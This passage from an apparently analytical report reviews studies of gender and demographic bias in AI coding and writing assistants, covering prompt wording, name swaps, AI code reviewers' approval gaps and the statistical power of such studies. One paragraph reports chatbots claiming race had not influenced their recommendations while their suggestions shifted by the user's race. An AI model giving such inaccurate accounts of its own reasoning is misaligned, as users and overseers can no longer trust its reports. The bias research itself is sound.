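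*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that websites could also become more alike, because people who build sites by describing them may accept whatever design the model usually produces. In one example, models tried to take culture into account but still gave a Japanese site their usual minimalist layout. They justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour pages dense with information.

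That example also shows why guessing is risky, since age and gender are poor guides to what a particular person wants. A 71-year-old retired programmer who asks for a personal site may get one about woodworking and email. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), most models given a demographic profile answered as a typical member of the group would and lost what was distinctive about the individual. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that, among models that respond to speech, those that adapted more to a speaker's gender on request also tended to stereotype more when gender was irrelevant.

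If an assistant guesses wrongly about a user, it can answer the wrong question. Eloundou and colleagues describe a request for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The balance between teaching and engineering projects changed with the user's name. An engineer called Mary doesn't benefit if the assistant assumes she is a teacher, and the assistant could ask which subject she meant in one sentence.

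An online shop's design has to suit its customers, so the owner's age and gender are usually the wrong things to adapt it to. A 70-year-old woman may sell skateboards to teenagers. If she tells the assistant who her customers are, that description is part of the task. *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI* (2026) describes a chat screen that a model designed for a senior academic with a smartphone. The model adapted the tone and layout but didn't include adjustable text size, which could have helped older users more than any guess about their taste.

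Entezami and Endres propose letting users see when an assistant personalises its work and choose how much it does so. Li (2025) interviewed 18 people about chatbot memory for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* and found that they also wanted detailed control over what a model stores and uses. Gupta and colleagues recommend a stricter default, in which tool makers keep demographic details away from the part of the system that writes code.

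The two proposals are compatible. An assistant could use what it knows about the project when writing code, and add personal details to the text only if the user agrees. A default is particularly important for the code, because people can't easily adjust what they don't notice. Asking the assistant isn't a reliable check either. Kantharuban and colleagues asked their chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations. Even when the chatbots said it hadn't, the suggestions for Asian, Black and Hispanic users had shifted towards places with more people of the user's race.

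### Does a different colour or file count harm anyone?

On its own, the number of files is a poor measure of quality. Suppose a shop has a green "Buy" button. The model can put the colour in the page itself:

```html
<style>.buy { background: green; }</style>
<button class="buy">Buy</button>
```

Or it can put the colour in a separate file, here called `shop.css`, and link to it:

```html
<link rel="stylesheet" href="shop.css">
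<button class="buy">Buy</button>
```

Customers see the same button either way. For a shop with one page, a beginner may find the first version easier to follow. But if 20 pages each contain their own copy of the colour, changing it takes 20 edits instead of one. We can't tell from the averages whether DeepSeek's women users were at a disadvantage as their shops grew or had code that was easier to understand at the start.

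Researchers could test whether the difference in files matters by giving programmers shops built for men and for women, without saying which were which, and asking them to make the same change to each. The difference would matter if the women's shops took longer to change or broke more often. A more basic test would be to run every shop and check whether customers can register, fill a cart and pay, and whether strangers can get into their accounts. A difference in those results would be much more serious than one extra file.

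Colour is usually a matter of taste, and the owner can change it with another request. The choice of colours would cause practical harm if it made one group's sites harder to read, which researchers could check by measuring the contrast between text and background. A purple site may also annoy someone who recognises the stereotype behind it, which is a legitimate complaint but a different one from getting a site that doesn't work.

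The sample text could do harm more directly, because a personal site often serves as a CV. If a young woman's site keeps "web design" where a young man's has "web development", an employer may consider them for different jobs. If her site has no contact section, the employer may not be able to reach her. To measure this, researchers would need to find out how many people keep the model's text, and then show employers sites that differ only in those details. Participants in the user study generally edited the text to match what they wanted, which is somewhat reassuring about the text.

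Building different software for different people could also have a slower effect on those who are learning to program. According to *Detecting Gender Stereotypes in Scratch Programming Tutorials* (2025), earlier research on Scratch, a programming language for children, linked stereotyped project themes to simpler code by girls. A project's theme can affect which programming ideas a child needs to use. An assistant that kept steering girls towards decorating pages and boys towards making them interactive might have a similar effect, but looking at one website per person can't show this. Researchers would have to follow learners through a course and compare what they could program without help at the end.

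## Does the way a request is worded change the answer?

Wording can change the length and style of an answer, but there is little evidence that a hedged or polite request produces code that fails more often. In the main experiment on code, pass rates stayed between 54% and 57% however the researchers phrased the request. In an experiment on workplace writing, models used slightly plainer language when a request was written in a style more common among women. Adding a woman's or a man's name to those requests made no clear difference.

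Hedges ("maybe", "I think"), indirect requests ("could you") and politeness are habits rather than facts about the user, such as a name or an age, so wording needs separate experiments. Some of these habits are more common among women on average, but women and men overlap heavily, so a model that responds differently to them also affects many men.

### Five ways to ask for the same function

In their third study, Janzen and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves instead of involving human users. They chose five small Python tasks: converting Roman numerals, listing the subsets of a list, checking an ISBN (the number that identifies a book), flattening nested lists and reading a grid in a spiral. Each task came in five versions.

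| Version | What it added to the task |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Provide a solution" |
| Male-coded | A direct request for a solution with two qualities, such as "optimized", "robust" or "decisive" |
| Female-coded | "Could you please", two qualities such as "clear", "readable" or "well-documented", a request for brief comments, and "Thanks!" |
| Male-coded with a name | The male-coded version, introduced by Jack, a computer science undergraduate |
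| Female-coded with a name | The female-coded version, introduced by Sarah, also an undergraduate |

The researchers sent these prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, using several randomness settings. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The small differences in pass rate between prompt versions were not statistically significant (p = 0.74), and each provider's models had similar rates across versions.

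Female-coded prompts produced longer programs with a higher maintainability index but worse Pylint scores than male-coded and neutral prompts did. These differences were far too consistent to be due to chance, at least on these five tasks.

These results are weak evidence of how models treat women, though, because the female-coded prompts asked for something different. A man who asked for readable, well-documented code with comments would presumably also get more lines and more comments. Comments alone raise the maintainability index, so the higher scores may mostly show that the models did what they were asked.

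A test of phrasing alone would change only "Write" to "Could you write". In Janzen and colleagues' first study, the direct and indirect requests were for different things, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing either.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of a name, because Jack and Sarah appeared only in prompts that already had gendered wording. Their introductions also mentioned being an undergraduate, which could make a model simplify its code. The researchers could have tested the name alone by adding only "I'm Jack" or "I'm Sarah" to the neutral prompt.

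The pass rates are surprisingly low for textbook exercises, possibly because of how the programs were tested. The ISBN task, for example, didn't specify a function name, so a test that required a particular name would reject correct programs that used another. If one or two tasks nearly always failed for a reason like this, wording could have affected only the others, and the steady average would be weaker evidence than it seems. Five tasks are also very few, and generating more programs for the same five doesn't make up for that.

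### Style and content are hard to separate

Researchers who try to change only the style of a request can change the task by accident. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) imagine a frustrated developer at 2 a.m. who needs to find "the longest increasing subsequence" of a list. They compare this with a formal request for a function that computes the subsequence's length, and describe the two as seeking identical functionality. But for the list 4, 1, 2, 5, a program written for the first request could reasonably return 1, 2, 5, while one written for the second should return 3. If the test expects 3, the first program would fail because the developer asked for something different, not because of the request's tone.

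Their experiment had stricter rules, such as keeping the name of each function unchanged. A model reworded 164 Python problems 90 times each, imitating moods such as anxious or confident and personalities such as a junior explorer or a senior architect. The researchers then gave the reworded problems to 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

Models that solved more problems were somewhat less consistent when the wording changed, but with only 14 models this could be chance (p = 0.12). We therefore can't assume that a more capable model will treat different ways of writing more equally. The experiment didn't compare women's and men's writing styles.

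Rewording a request can also change a program's structure without affecting whether it works. In *Code Roulette* (2025), Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues added typos to requests, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased the whole request. They then scored how similar the resulting programs were in structure, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

Answers to the same prompt had a similarity score of only about 0.7 on open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote. When they changed a tenth of the prompt, the score fell below 0.5. Programs for standard coding exercises stayed more alike, perhaps partly because some of those exercises were in the models' training data.

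Two users who describe the same app in different words may get quite different code. Paleyes and colleagues didn't test whether the programs worked, so their results don't show that either user would get worse code. Some of the difference would appear even if both users sent the same words.

### Plainer letters for hedged requests

The most direct evidence about gendered style comes from workplace writing. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) uses 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters.

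The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. The version associated with women had more hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and words such as "we" and "our", while the version associated with men was more direct. For a visa letter request, for instance, one version included "Could you possibly help us out" and the other "Write a cover letter". They sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model, all well behind the models people use in late 2026.

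Requests written in the style associated with women generally produced text that was easier to read, with shorter words and a less formal tone. The averages below, from a repeat of the experiment that also included names, show that the differences were small.

| Average answer | Email, women's style | Email, men's style | Job application, women's style | Job application, men's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
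| Words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53 | 51 | 34 | 31 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Letters per word | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, requests in the women's style also got shorter answers, but this is the paper's weakest finding. In the main experiment, only GPT-4's emails differed significantly in word count, and in the repeat no type of document did. There were other exceptions. GPT-4's emails had a more varied vocabulary, which the researchers treat as a sign of sophistication, when the request was in the women's style. Mistral showed only one weak difference for job applications. Neither Mistral nor Gemma showed any for resignation letters, but with 27 requests the researchers could easily have missed one.

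Plainer writing isn't necessarily worse, especially in an email to colleagues. To see how the differences might come across, Van Koevering and Field asked GPT-4 to compare 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters. It judged the writers equally competent in 67 pairs, preferred the answer to the men's style in 25, and preferred the answer to the women's style in 11. This suggests the difference could matter to a reader, but the check was incomplete and involved no human employers.

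These results don't apply directly to code, because programmers usually want code that is easy to read, and a simpler function may be the better one. The equivalent harm would be a program that leaves out a check or handles fewer inputs, which a readability score can't detect.

### Did the models copy the style or react to it?

A model might write plainer text because the request was plain. Van Koevering and Field call this mirroring and tested for it in two ways. First, they checked how well the complexity of a request predicted the complexity of GPT-4's answer. The strongest link explained 34% of the variation between answers, and most were much weaker. Second, they counted hedges and the other features in the answers. Emails answering requests in the women's style averaged about 1.5 hedges, compared with 1.0 for the men's style, but copied features like these only partly explained a few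 differences.

The politeness results are clearer evidence that GPT-4 doesn't simply copy the style of a request. Requests in the women's style had at least seven times as many polite expressions as those in the men's style, but the answers to both were about equally polite. GPT-4 seems to have adjusted its politeness to the kind of document instead.

The first test is less convincing than it may sound. In job applications, the readability of the request accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the readability of the answer. The gap between the two styles was only about three points, which is probably small compared with the normal variation between letters, so mirroring of that strength might explain the whole gap. A stronger test would compare answers to equally readable requests in the two styles.

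Length followed a different pattern, as longer requests tended to get shorter answers. Hedges and tag questions usually make a request longer, which may be why GPT-4's emails were shorter.

The rewriting could also have caused some of the differences. People who judged 60 of the rewritten requests agreed that 57 asked for the same thing as the original, but that left some room for changes. In one example, the women's version of a request for a sailing instructor's cover letter asked the model to make it "more engaging" and to bring out the writer's passion for sailing, while the men's version just asked for a better letter. A livelier, less formal letter would be a sensible response to the women's version.

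The women's versions were exaggerated too. Requests for emails averaged nine hedges in the women's style and about three in the men's. In a separate check, people rated the prompts' realism from 1 to 5. The men's style scored 4.33, almost the same as real prompts (4.37), but the women's style scored 3.35. The experiment therefore compared fairly natural requests with slightly odd ones. Most women's requests contain far fewer hedges, so any effect on their answers is likely to be smaller.

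### Newer models and politeness

Newer models can still react to writing style, but later research doesn't show that they favour the way men write. In *StabilityBench* (2026), Kondrup, Yang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on health questions and on requests they should refuse. The researchers simulated users who wrote in either an assertive or a softened style, using this as a rough stand-in for gender.

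After details such as the user's first language or style were added, some models failed more than 17% of the health questions they had previously answered well. On the safety test, the figure reached 12.5%. The paper doesn't report which style did worse. Part of the effect could come from the extra conversation before the question or from randomness between runs.

Research on politeness is similarly inconclusive. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 questions about mathematics, science and history in five tones. GPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly when the prompt was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude. The difference is two questions out of 50, so a different set of questions could easily give another result.

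*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, which ran 570 questions through GPT-4o ten times in each tone. GPT-4o answered 88.5% correctly on average with very polite prompts and 88.6% with flattering ones. The ten very polite runs ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%, so scores varied more between runs with the same wording than between the averages for those two tones.

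The effect of politeness may also depend on the model and language. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 responses to prompts in three languages for qualities such as clarity and depth. Llama's scores varied by up to 11.5% with tone, while GPT's were less affected by hostility. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) describes earlier research in which the most effective level of politeness differed between English, Chinese and Japanese. These findings give no good reason to tell programmers to stop saying "please", particularly as none of these politeness tests measured whether code worked.

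### What a name changes

Van Koevering and Field also tested names by adding an instruction to sign off as a particular person. They used the ten most common women's and ten most common men's names in the 1990 US census. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity, whichever style the request used.

The name may still have had a small effect. When requests for emails were in the women's style, the answers averaged 193 words with a woman's name and 210 with a man's. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it would take a larger experiment to rule out a small effect.

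OpenAI's study of user names, published in October 2024, was much larger. Eloundou and colleagues took about 1.1 million opening messages that subscribers had sent to ChatGPT and generated new answers as if the users had different names. To study gender, they used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names in US birth records since 1960. They used another 320 names to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users. The requests stayed the same, so only the name could cause a consistent difference in the answers.

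GPT-4o rated answers from GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, and its ratings showed no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or overall quality by gender or race. GPT-4o also compared pairs of answers for subtler differences, across all chats and within tasks such as debugging.

| GPT-4o's judgement | Answer to a woman's name | Answer to a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler language, all chats | 52.1% | 47.9% |
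| More concise, all chats | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| Simpler language, debugging | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Shorter, debugging | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| More technical, debugging | 49.1% | 50.9% |

If names made no difference, each row would be 50–50, with ties split evenly. In debugging, the simpler answer went to the woman's name about 51 times in 100 and to the man's name 49 times. The researchers could detect such a small difference because they used up to 20,000 prompts per task, but nobody would notice it in their own chats. On a sample of answers, people's average judgement of which was simpler agreed with GPT-4o's only 58% of the time.

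The tasks included writing Python, fixing errors and tidying up code. The researchers didn't run the programs, so they could have missed a small difference in how often the code worked. The model is also old, so the figures are mainly useful as a record of name effects in 2024.

Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the model got the user's name from ChatGPT's memory as when it got the name from custom instructions. OpenAI surrounded the custom instructions with hidden text telling the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may have helped reduce the stereotypes.

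### Removing a name leaves the wording

Van Koevering and Field provide the fairest comparison of names and style, because they varied both in the same requests. Style made a small but fairly consistent difference, while names had no clear effect. The comparison was somewhat uneven, however, because one name at the end of a request is a much weaker signal than nine hedges. OpenAI's experiment detected an effect of names, but only by comparing thousands of answers.

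Wording can also change whether a user's name affects the answer. In Eloundou and colleagues' test of the ambiguous "ECE" request, the name affected the mix of projects when the request was for "5" of them, but not when it was for "some". A test that uses only one wording can therefore be misleading about the effect of a name.

If hedges, "please" or "we" in a prompt lead a model to give a plainer answer, removing the user's name won't prevent it, because those words are still there. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names can't detect differences caused by how people write or what they ask about. Their results could be correct about names and still miss a larger gap between real groups of users.

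Van Koevering and Field also suggest that models may use style as a clue to gender. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the small Llama model. The classifiers could tell the two styles apart 98.8% of the time, but could tell women's names from men's only 71.7% of the time. Both signals were strongest in the same layer of the model. In the abstract, the researchers interpret this as a sign of a shared mechanism, but in their analysis they describe the two signals as largely independent.

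A model can respond to a hedge without guessing the writer's gender. It might treat "maybe we could" as a sign of an informal request and answer informally. Women could still be affected more often if they write that way more often, and training the model only to ignore gender wouldn't solve the problem.

A tool could rewrite requests in a standard style before the model sees them, but this might change what the user meant. Van Koevering and Field prefer training models to write for the reader of a document instead of matching the style of the request. They point out that GPT-4 already does something like this with politeness. For a coding assistant, this would mean following the project's requirements and conventions whether the user writes "Fix this" or "Could we maybe fix this?"

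## Do AI reviewers judge women's and men's code differently?

In the main study of this question, AI reviewers approved women's programs more often than men's. The difference may well be due to chance, because the researchers counted 11 reviews of each program as reviews of 11 separate programs. The AI reviewers also had no information about who wrote the code. Human evaluators have rated women's work lower in several studies, but in the most careful comparison that gap disappeared when people saw only the code.

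### The gap in approvals

Janzen and colleagues had 11 models review each of the 97 programs that participants in their second study had produced with an assistant's help. The models approved programs submitted by women in 70.6% of reviews and programs submitted by men in 62.9% (p ≈ 0.008).

| Provider | Models | Approval, women's code | Approval, men's code | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
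| Anthropic | 2 | 84.6% | 81.9% | 2.7 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 76.9% | 72.8% | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 65.0% | 54.6% | 10.4 | 0.10 |
| Groq (Llama) | 2 | 52.6% | 36.2% | 16.4 | 0.04 |

Groq runs other developers' models, so the last row describes two Llama models from Meta. Janzen and colleagues call Groq the most biased provider in their study, but the evidence for ranking the providers is weak. With four providers, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the four has one that low. A rough calculation also gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the difference between Groq's gap and Anthropic's.

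### What the reviewers could see

The reviewers' instructions contain the code and a request for a one-word verdict, but do not mention who wrote it. So if the gap is real, something in the programs must have caused it.

The reviewer could have approved more of the women's programs without detecting gender. The women's programs may have looked a little tidier, since on average they had a slightly higher maintainability index and lower complexity than the men's, although neither difference was significant. Participants also chose their own assistants, and a reviewer might prefer the style of one assistant's code to another's.

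Superficial features can affect an AI reviewer's verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) altered correct and incorrect solutions to programming contest problems without changing what the programs did. When they added the comment "correct code" to Python programs, GPT-4o accepted 92% of the correct ones, up from 85%, and 49% of the incorrect ones, up from 37%. A comment suggesting that the author was inexperienced instead lowered these rates to 80% and 29%. Replacing the variable names with long random strings made Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more of the incorrect Python programs.

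Janzen and colleagues' AI reviewers also weren't told what task each program was meant to perform. A model reviewing the password checker, for example, couldn't tell from its instructions that a valid password must not contain spaces. Only 40 of the 97 programs passed their tests, yet the models gave about 704 approvals in 1,067 reviews. Even if the models approved every working program every time, at least 264 of those approvals went to programs that failed.

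More approvals aren't necessarily an advantage for women, because a programmer whose faulty code gets through review may have to deal with the bug later, when it is harder to fix.

### Why 1,067 reviews are not 1,067 observations

The p-value of 0.008 comes from a test that counts every review as a separate piece of evidence, but the 11 reviews of a program all concern the same code. If the program has an obvious error, most of the reviewers will probably reject it, and the eleventh rejection adds little evidence to the first ten. If the reviewers always agreed, the study would have only 97 independent observations, one for each program.

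Statisticians allow for this with a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of reviews per program, which is 11. The correlation measures how much the reviewers agree about a program, from 0 if they agree only as often as we would expect by chance to 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would provide the same information.

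Correcting for the design effect means dividing the paper's test statistic, 2.67, by the design effect's square root. The statistic has to stay above about 1.96 for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the design effect can be at most (2.67 / 1.96)², or about 1.86. Since the design effect is 1 + 10 × correlation, the result stops being significant when the correlation exceeds about 0.09.

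| Correlation between reviews of the same program | Design effect | Equivalent independent reviews | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,067 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 711 | 0.03 |
| 0.09 | 1.9 | 562 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 3.0 | 356 | 0.12 |
| 0.40 | 5.0 | 213 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 97 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.09 is very low. Two reviewers who each approved 66% of programs at random would agree about 55% of the time, and a correlation of 0.09 would raise that to about 59%.

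The paper doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed, but there is reason to expect a higher correlation, because nine of the programs contained errors that prevented the researchers from measuring their complexity. If every model rejected those nine and the verdicts on the others were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.20. The gap could then plausibly be anything from 2 points in men's favour to 18 points in women's. Many participants also submitted two programs, so the 97 programs aren't fully independent.

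The best estimate is still that the models approved women's programs almost eight percentage points more often than men's. A simple way to test this properly would be to calculate each program's approval rate across the 11 models, then compare the 39 rates for women's programs with the 58 for men's.

### Reviewers called Jack and Sarah

In their third study, Janzen and colleagues varied the reviewer instead of the author. Models wrote all the code from the researchers' male-coded, female-coded and neutral prompts. The same 11 models then reviewed it in three roles: Jack, a decisive engineer focused on efficiency; Sarah, a concise engineer focused on maintainability; and a senior engineer with no name.

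The Anthropic models responded identically in all three roles, while the Llama models varied most. The Llama and OpenAI models tended to be stricter as Sarah than as Jack, and DeepSeek's results were mixed. Sarah was usually at least as strict as Jack, who was more lenient towards code from the male-coded prompts.

Jack and Sarah also had different priorities, so these differences don't show how a reviewer's gender affects the models' judgments of code. A reviewer told to focus on maintainability has an obvious reason to reject a program that works but is hard to change. The researchers would have needed to give Jack and Sarah the same description to isolate the effect of the name.

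AI reviewers also react to many other details in their instructions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a coding task, and added various cues to the prompt without changing the answers. When the answers were tests for a program, a distracting cue lowered a GPT model's accuracy from 77% to 63%. A change in verdicts between Jack and Sarah could be due to this general sensitivity to the prompt rather than to gender.

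The paper reports that models in the role of Jack approved code from female-coded prompts significantly more often (p = 0.049). The results for the other two roles were not significant. Correcting for three tests would lower the threshold to 0.017, so the result for Jack would no longer be significant.

Even a much smaller p-value wouldn't show that Jack favoured women. The female-coded prompts asked for qualities such as readability, and the reviewers had to judge whether the code was readable. They may have approved code from those prompts more often because the model that wrote it had followed its instructions.

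### How people rate women's and men's code

A large study of human evaluators found a gap in the other direction. *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2025) analysed about 60,000 practice job interviews on a website where programmers interviewed each other by video. The interviewers rated women's code quality 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's. This difference is small enough that a randomly chosen man would be rated higher than a randomly chosen woman about 53% of the time. Women and men received similar ratings for communication.

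Differences in correctness explained only part of the gap. After the website introduced automatic tests, the gap in code ratings was 11% of a standard deviation. Between women and men whose code passed the same share of tests, it was 8%. At first, the website gave the tests to randomly chosen pairs of users. Having the tests raised ratings for both women and men but didn't narrow the gap.

The researchers then had computer science students rate 456 of the programs without seeing the interviews. Each student rated four programs, two with the author's first name and a gendered picture and two with only initials. The students didn't rate women's code lower in either case, although the original interviewers had rated the women lower for the same programs.

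Amer and colleagues conclude that the bias arises during conversation. The gap was also wider in longer sessions, though this result was no longer significant in their most detailed analysis. The students weren't the original interviewers, so the comparison changed the people involved as well as removing the conversation. Still, the researchers chose students with backgrounds similar to those of the website's users, and adjusting for the remaining differences in education and gender barely affected the results.

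Other research suggests that knowing the author's gender can be enough to affect a review. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which women and men were both harsher on contributions they believed came from women, though they said they had not considered gender. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Reviewers accepted women's contributions more often than men's when the author's gender wasn't visible, but less often when it was. The women and men had submitted different code, so the women's higher acceptance rate when gender wasn't visible could mean that their contributions were better.

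### When reviewers hear that AI helped

People may also judge the programmer differently from the program. In Gai, Hou and Tu's experiment with 1,026 engineers, described earlier, participants rated programmers as less competent when they believed AI had helped with the code, and the drop was about twice as large for women as for men. According to Dataconomy, participants also credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted work and men with 40%.

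News reports conflict on some of these findings. According to LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025), engineers rated the code itself 9% worse. But 9% matches the fall in competence ratings, from 6.80 to 6.18 on the 11-point scale. The code's rating fell only from 7.02 to 6.90, which could easily be chance. In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai says men who used AI weren't penalised, but Dataconomy's figures show that they were, though less than women.

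Headlines also overstate the evidence that the penalty is larger for women. If the four groups in the experiment were about the same size, the difference between women's and men's penalties has a p-value of roughly 0.09. The clearest sign of unequal treatment was that men who hadn't adopted the company's AI tool rated women 1.79 points lower when AI had helped.

The penalty may disappear where almost everyone uses AI. Butler and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short programs. Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code, and telling them that AI had helped write a program made no detectable difference to their ratings of the code or its author. They rated the same code lower when its author had a junior job title, much as GPT-4o was less likely to accept programs with a beginner's comment. The study doesn't show whether women still face a larger penalty for using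 AI, because the fictional authors had names such as Pat and Skylar that didn't reveal their gender.

### Do AI reviewers reverse the human bias?

The studies tested different situations, so they don't show that people undervalue women's code and AI reviewers correct for it. The interviewers had spoken to the programmers, while the AI reviewers saw only code. The closest human comparison is the students who saw initials, and they rated women's and men's programs about equally. The AI reviewers' eight-point gap may be due to chance, so it isn't clearly different from the students' result.

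The results suggest that hiding the author's name from an AI reviewer may not produce equal approval rates, since the reviewers in Janzen and colleagues' study never had the name. The results don't show how a model would respond if it saw the name. An AI reviewer built into a real project may find the name in the change history, so it could react to gender in ways that neither study would have detected.

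## What would it take to show that a difference is real?

Showing that a difference is real would take far more people than these experiments recruited, and a way to change who the user appears to be without changing the request. The experiments with real programmers could reliably detect only very large gaps between women and men. Experiments with invented users could detect smaller gaps, but they relied on descriptions that few people would type. A better study would collect requests from real people and send each one again with only the user's apparent identity changed.

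### How large a gap could these studies have found?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means that if a gap of a certain size exists, the study has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. When a study compares the averages of two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest gap it can detect this reliably, in standard deviations, is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 0.05 threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. For the 19 women and 20 men in the experiment by Basha and colleagues, the formula gives 0.9 standard deviations. Their times on the web scraper averaged 66 minutes, with a standard deviation of 34, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if one group was on average about half an hour slower than the other.

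The researchers calculated that they needed at least 16 participants to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 95% power, but the standard formula for two separate groups gives more than 160 people in each. With 39 participants, the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting a gap of that size between women and men. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed smaller differences. They had hoped for 54 participants and raised the payment from $25 to $30, but even 54 would have lowered the detectable gap only to about 0.8 standard deviations.

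Pass rates need larger samples, because each attempt gives only a pass or a fail. To detect a difference between pass rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts, where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. For pass rates of 67% and 65%, this is 7.85 × (0.2211 + 0.2275) / 0.0004, or roughly 8,800.

| Gap in a pass rate near 66% | Independent attempts needed per group | Problems needed if a model answers each one for both users |
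|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 85 |
| 5 points | 1,400 | 350 |
| 2 points | 8,800 | 2,200 |
| 1 point | 35,000 | 8,800 |

Janzen and colleagues had 39 programs by women and 58 by men, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 29 points. Having each person write many programs would help less than the formula suggests, because attempts by the same person aren't independent.

The numbers in the last column are lower because comparing answers to the same problem removes differences in difficulty. They are based on about 11% of outcomes changing between the two users, as happened with Gemini in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used 1,055 problems, about half the number needed to detect a two-point gap. If most of the changed outcomes were random, running every problem three times with each description would have been enough for one comparison, and four times would have been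 enough for all 18 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### When "no significant difference" means little

A very small study will usually find no significant difference whether or not one exists. To show that two groups get nearly the same results, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would consider too small to matter. Then they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the data support the claim that any difference is too small to matter.

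In the password and hashtag tasks, men's pass rate was 4.6 points higher than women's. The 90% interval runs from a 12-point lead for women to a 21-point lead for men, so the result would fail an equivalence test even with a margin of 20 points. For Gemini's contest solutions, a rough interval runs from a 0.6-point lead for users described as women to a 0.8-point lead for those described as men, so that result would pass with a margin of one point.

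Neither gap is statistically significant, but only the Gemini result is good evidence that the true gap is small, and it applies only to that model, those puzzles and that way of describing the user. A proper test would also set the margin before anyone saw the results. With a five-point margin and a pass rate near 66%, it would need about 1,500 independent attempts per group, even if the true gap were zero.

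### When a gender gap is really an experience gap

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a gap but doesn't explain it. In Janzen and colleagues' first study, for example, women and men differed in work experience and in how often they used language models, and either difference could produce a gap that looks like an effect of gender.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men each write one program with an assistant, and that experienced programmers succeed 70% of the time and students 40%, regardless of gender.

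| Programs that work | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmers | 21 of 30 (70%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Students | 28 of 70 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Everyone | 49 of 100 (49%) | 61 of 100 (61%) |

Men appear to be 12 points ahead, but the gap disappears when we compare people with similar experience. It came entirely from the mix of experience levels in each group. With different numbers, the mix could also hide a real gap.

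Matching people this way is difficult in a small sample. In the experiment by Basha and colleagues, seven participants had used Python for about a year, 21 for two or three years and 11 for at least four. Even if the seven least experienced had been split as evenly as possible between women and men, the comparison would have involved three or four people of each gender.

Studies also need to measure experience in the same way as one another. *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic* (Etsenake and Nagappan, 2024) reviewed 88 papers on people programming with language models. Each study that sorted people into novices and experts defined those groups differently, and 27 studies included both groups without checking whether expertise affected the results. A short programming test, like the one Thorgeirsson and colleagues gave their students in Zurich, is easier to compare across studies than a job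 title or years of practice.

Matching on too much can hide a real difference, however. Suppose women use assistants less often because the answers they got in the past were less useful. Comparing only women and men who use assistants equally often would then leave out part of the harm the study was looking for. Programming skill is a safer basis for matching, and researchers can report results with and without adjusting for how often people use AI.

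### Too few non-binary participants

Janzen and colleagues excluded the two participants in their first study who identified as something other than a woman or a man, and Basha and colleagues had no such participants in their experiment. These studies therefore provide no evidence about how well non-binary programmers do with an assistant.

If 2% of volunteers were non-binary, a study would need 5,000 volunteers to include 100 non-binary people. To get enough non-binary programmers, researchers would have to recruit them specifically, perhaps across several universities and countries. Adding the few who do take part to the women's group would make that group larger, but it could hide a difference that affects only women or only non-binary people.

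### Invented users and real ones

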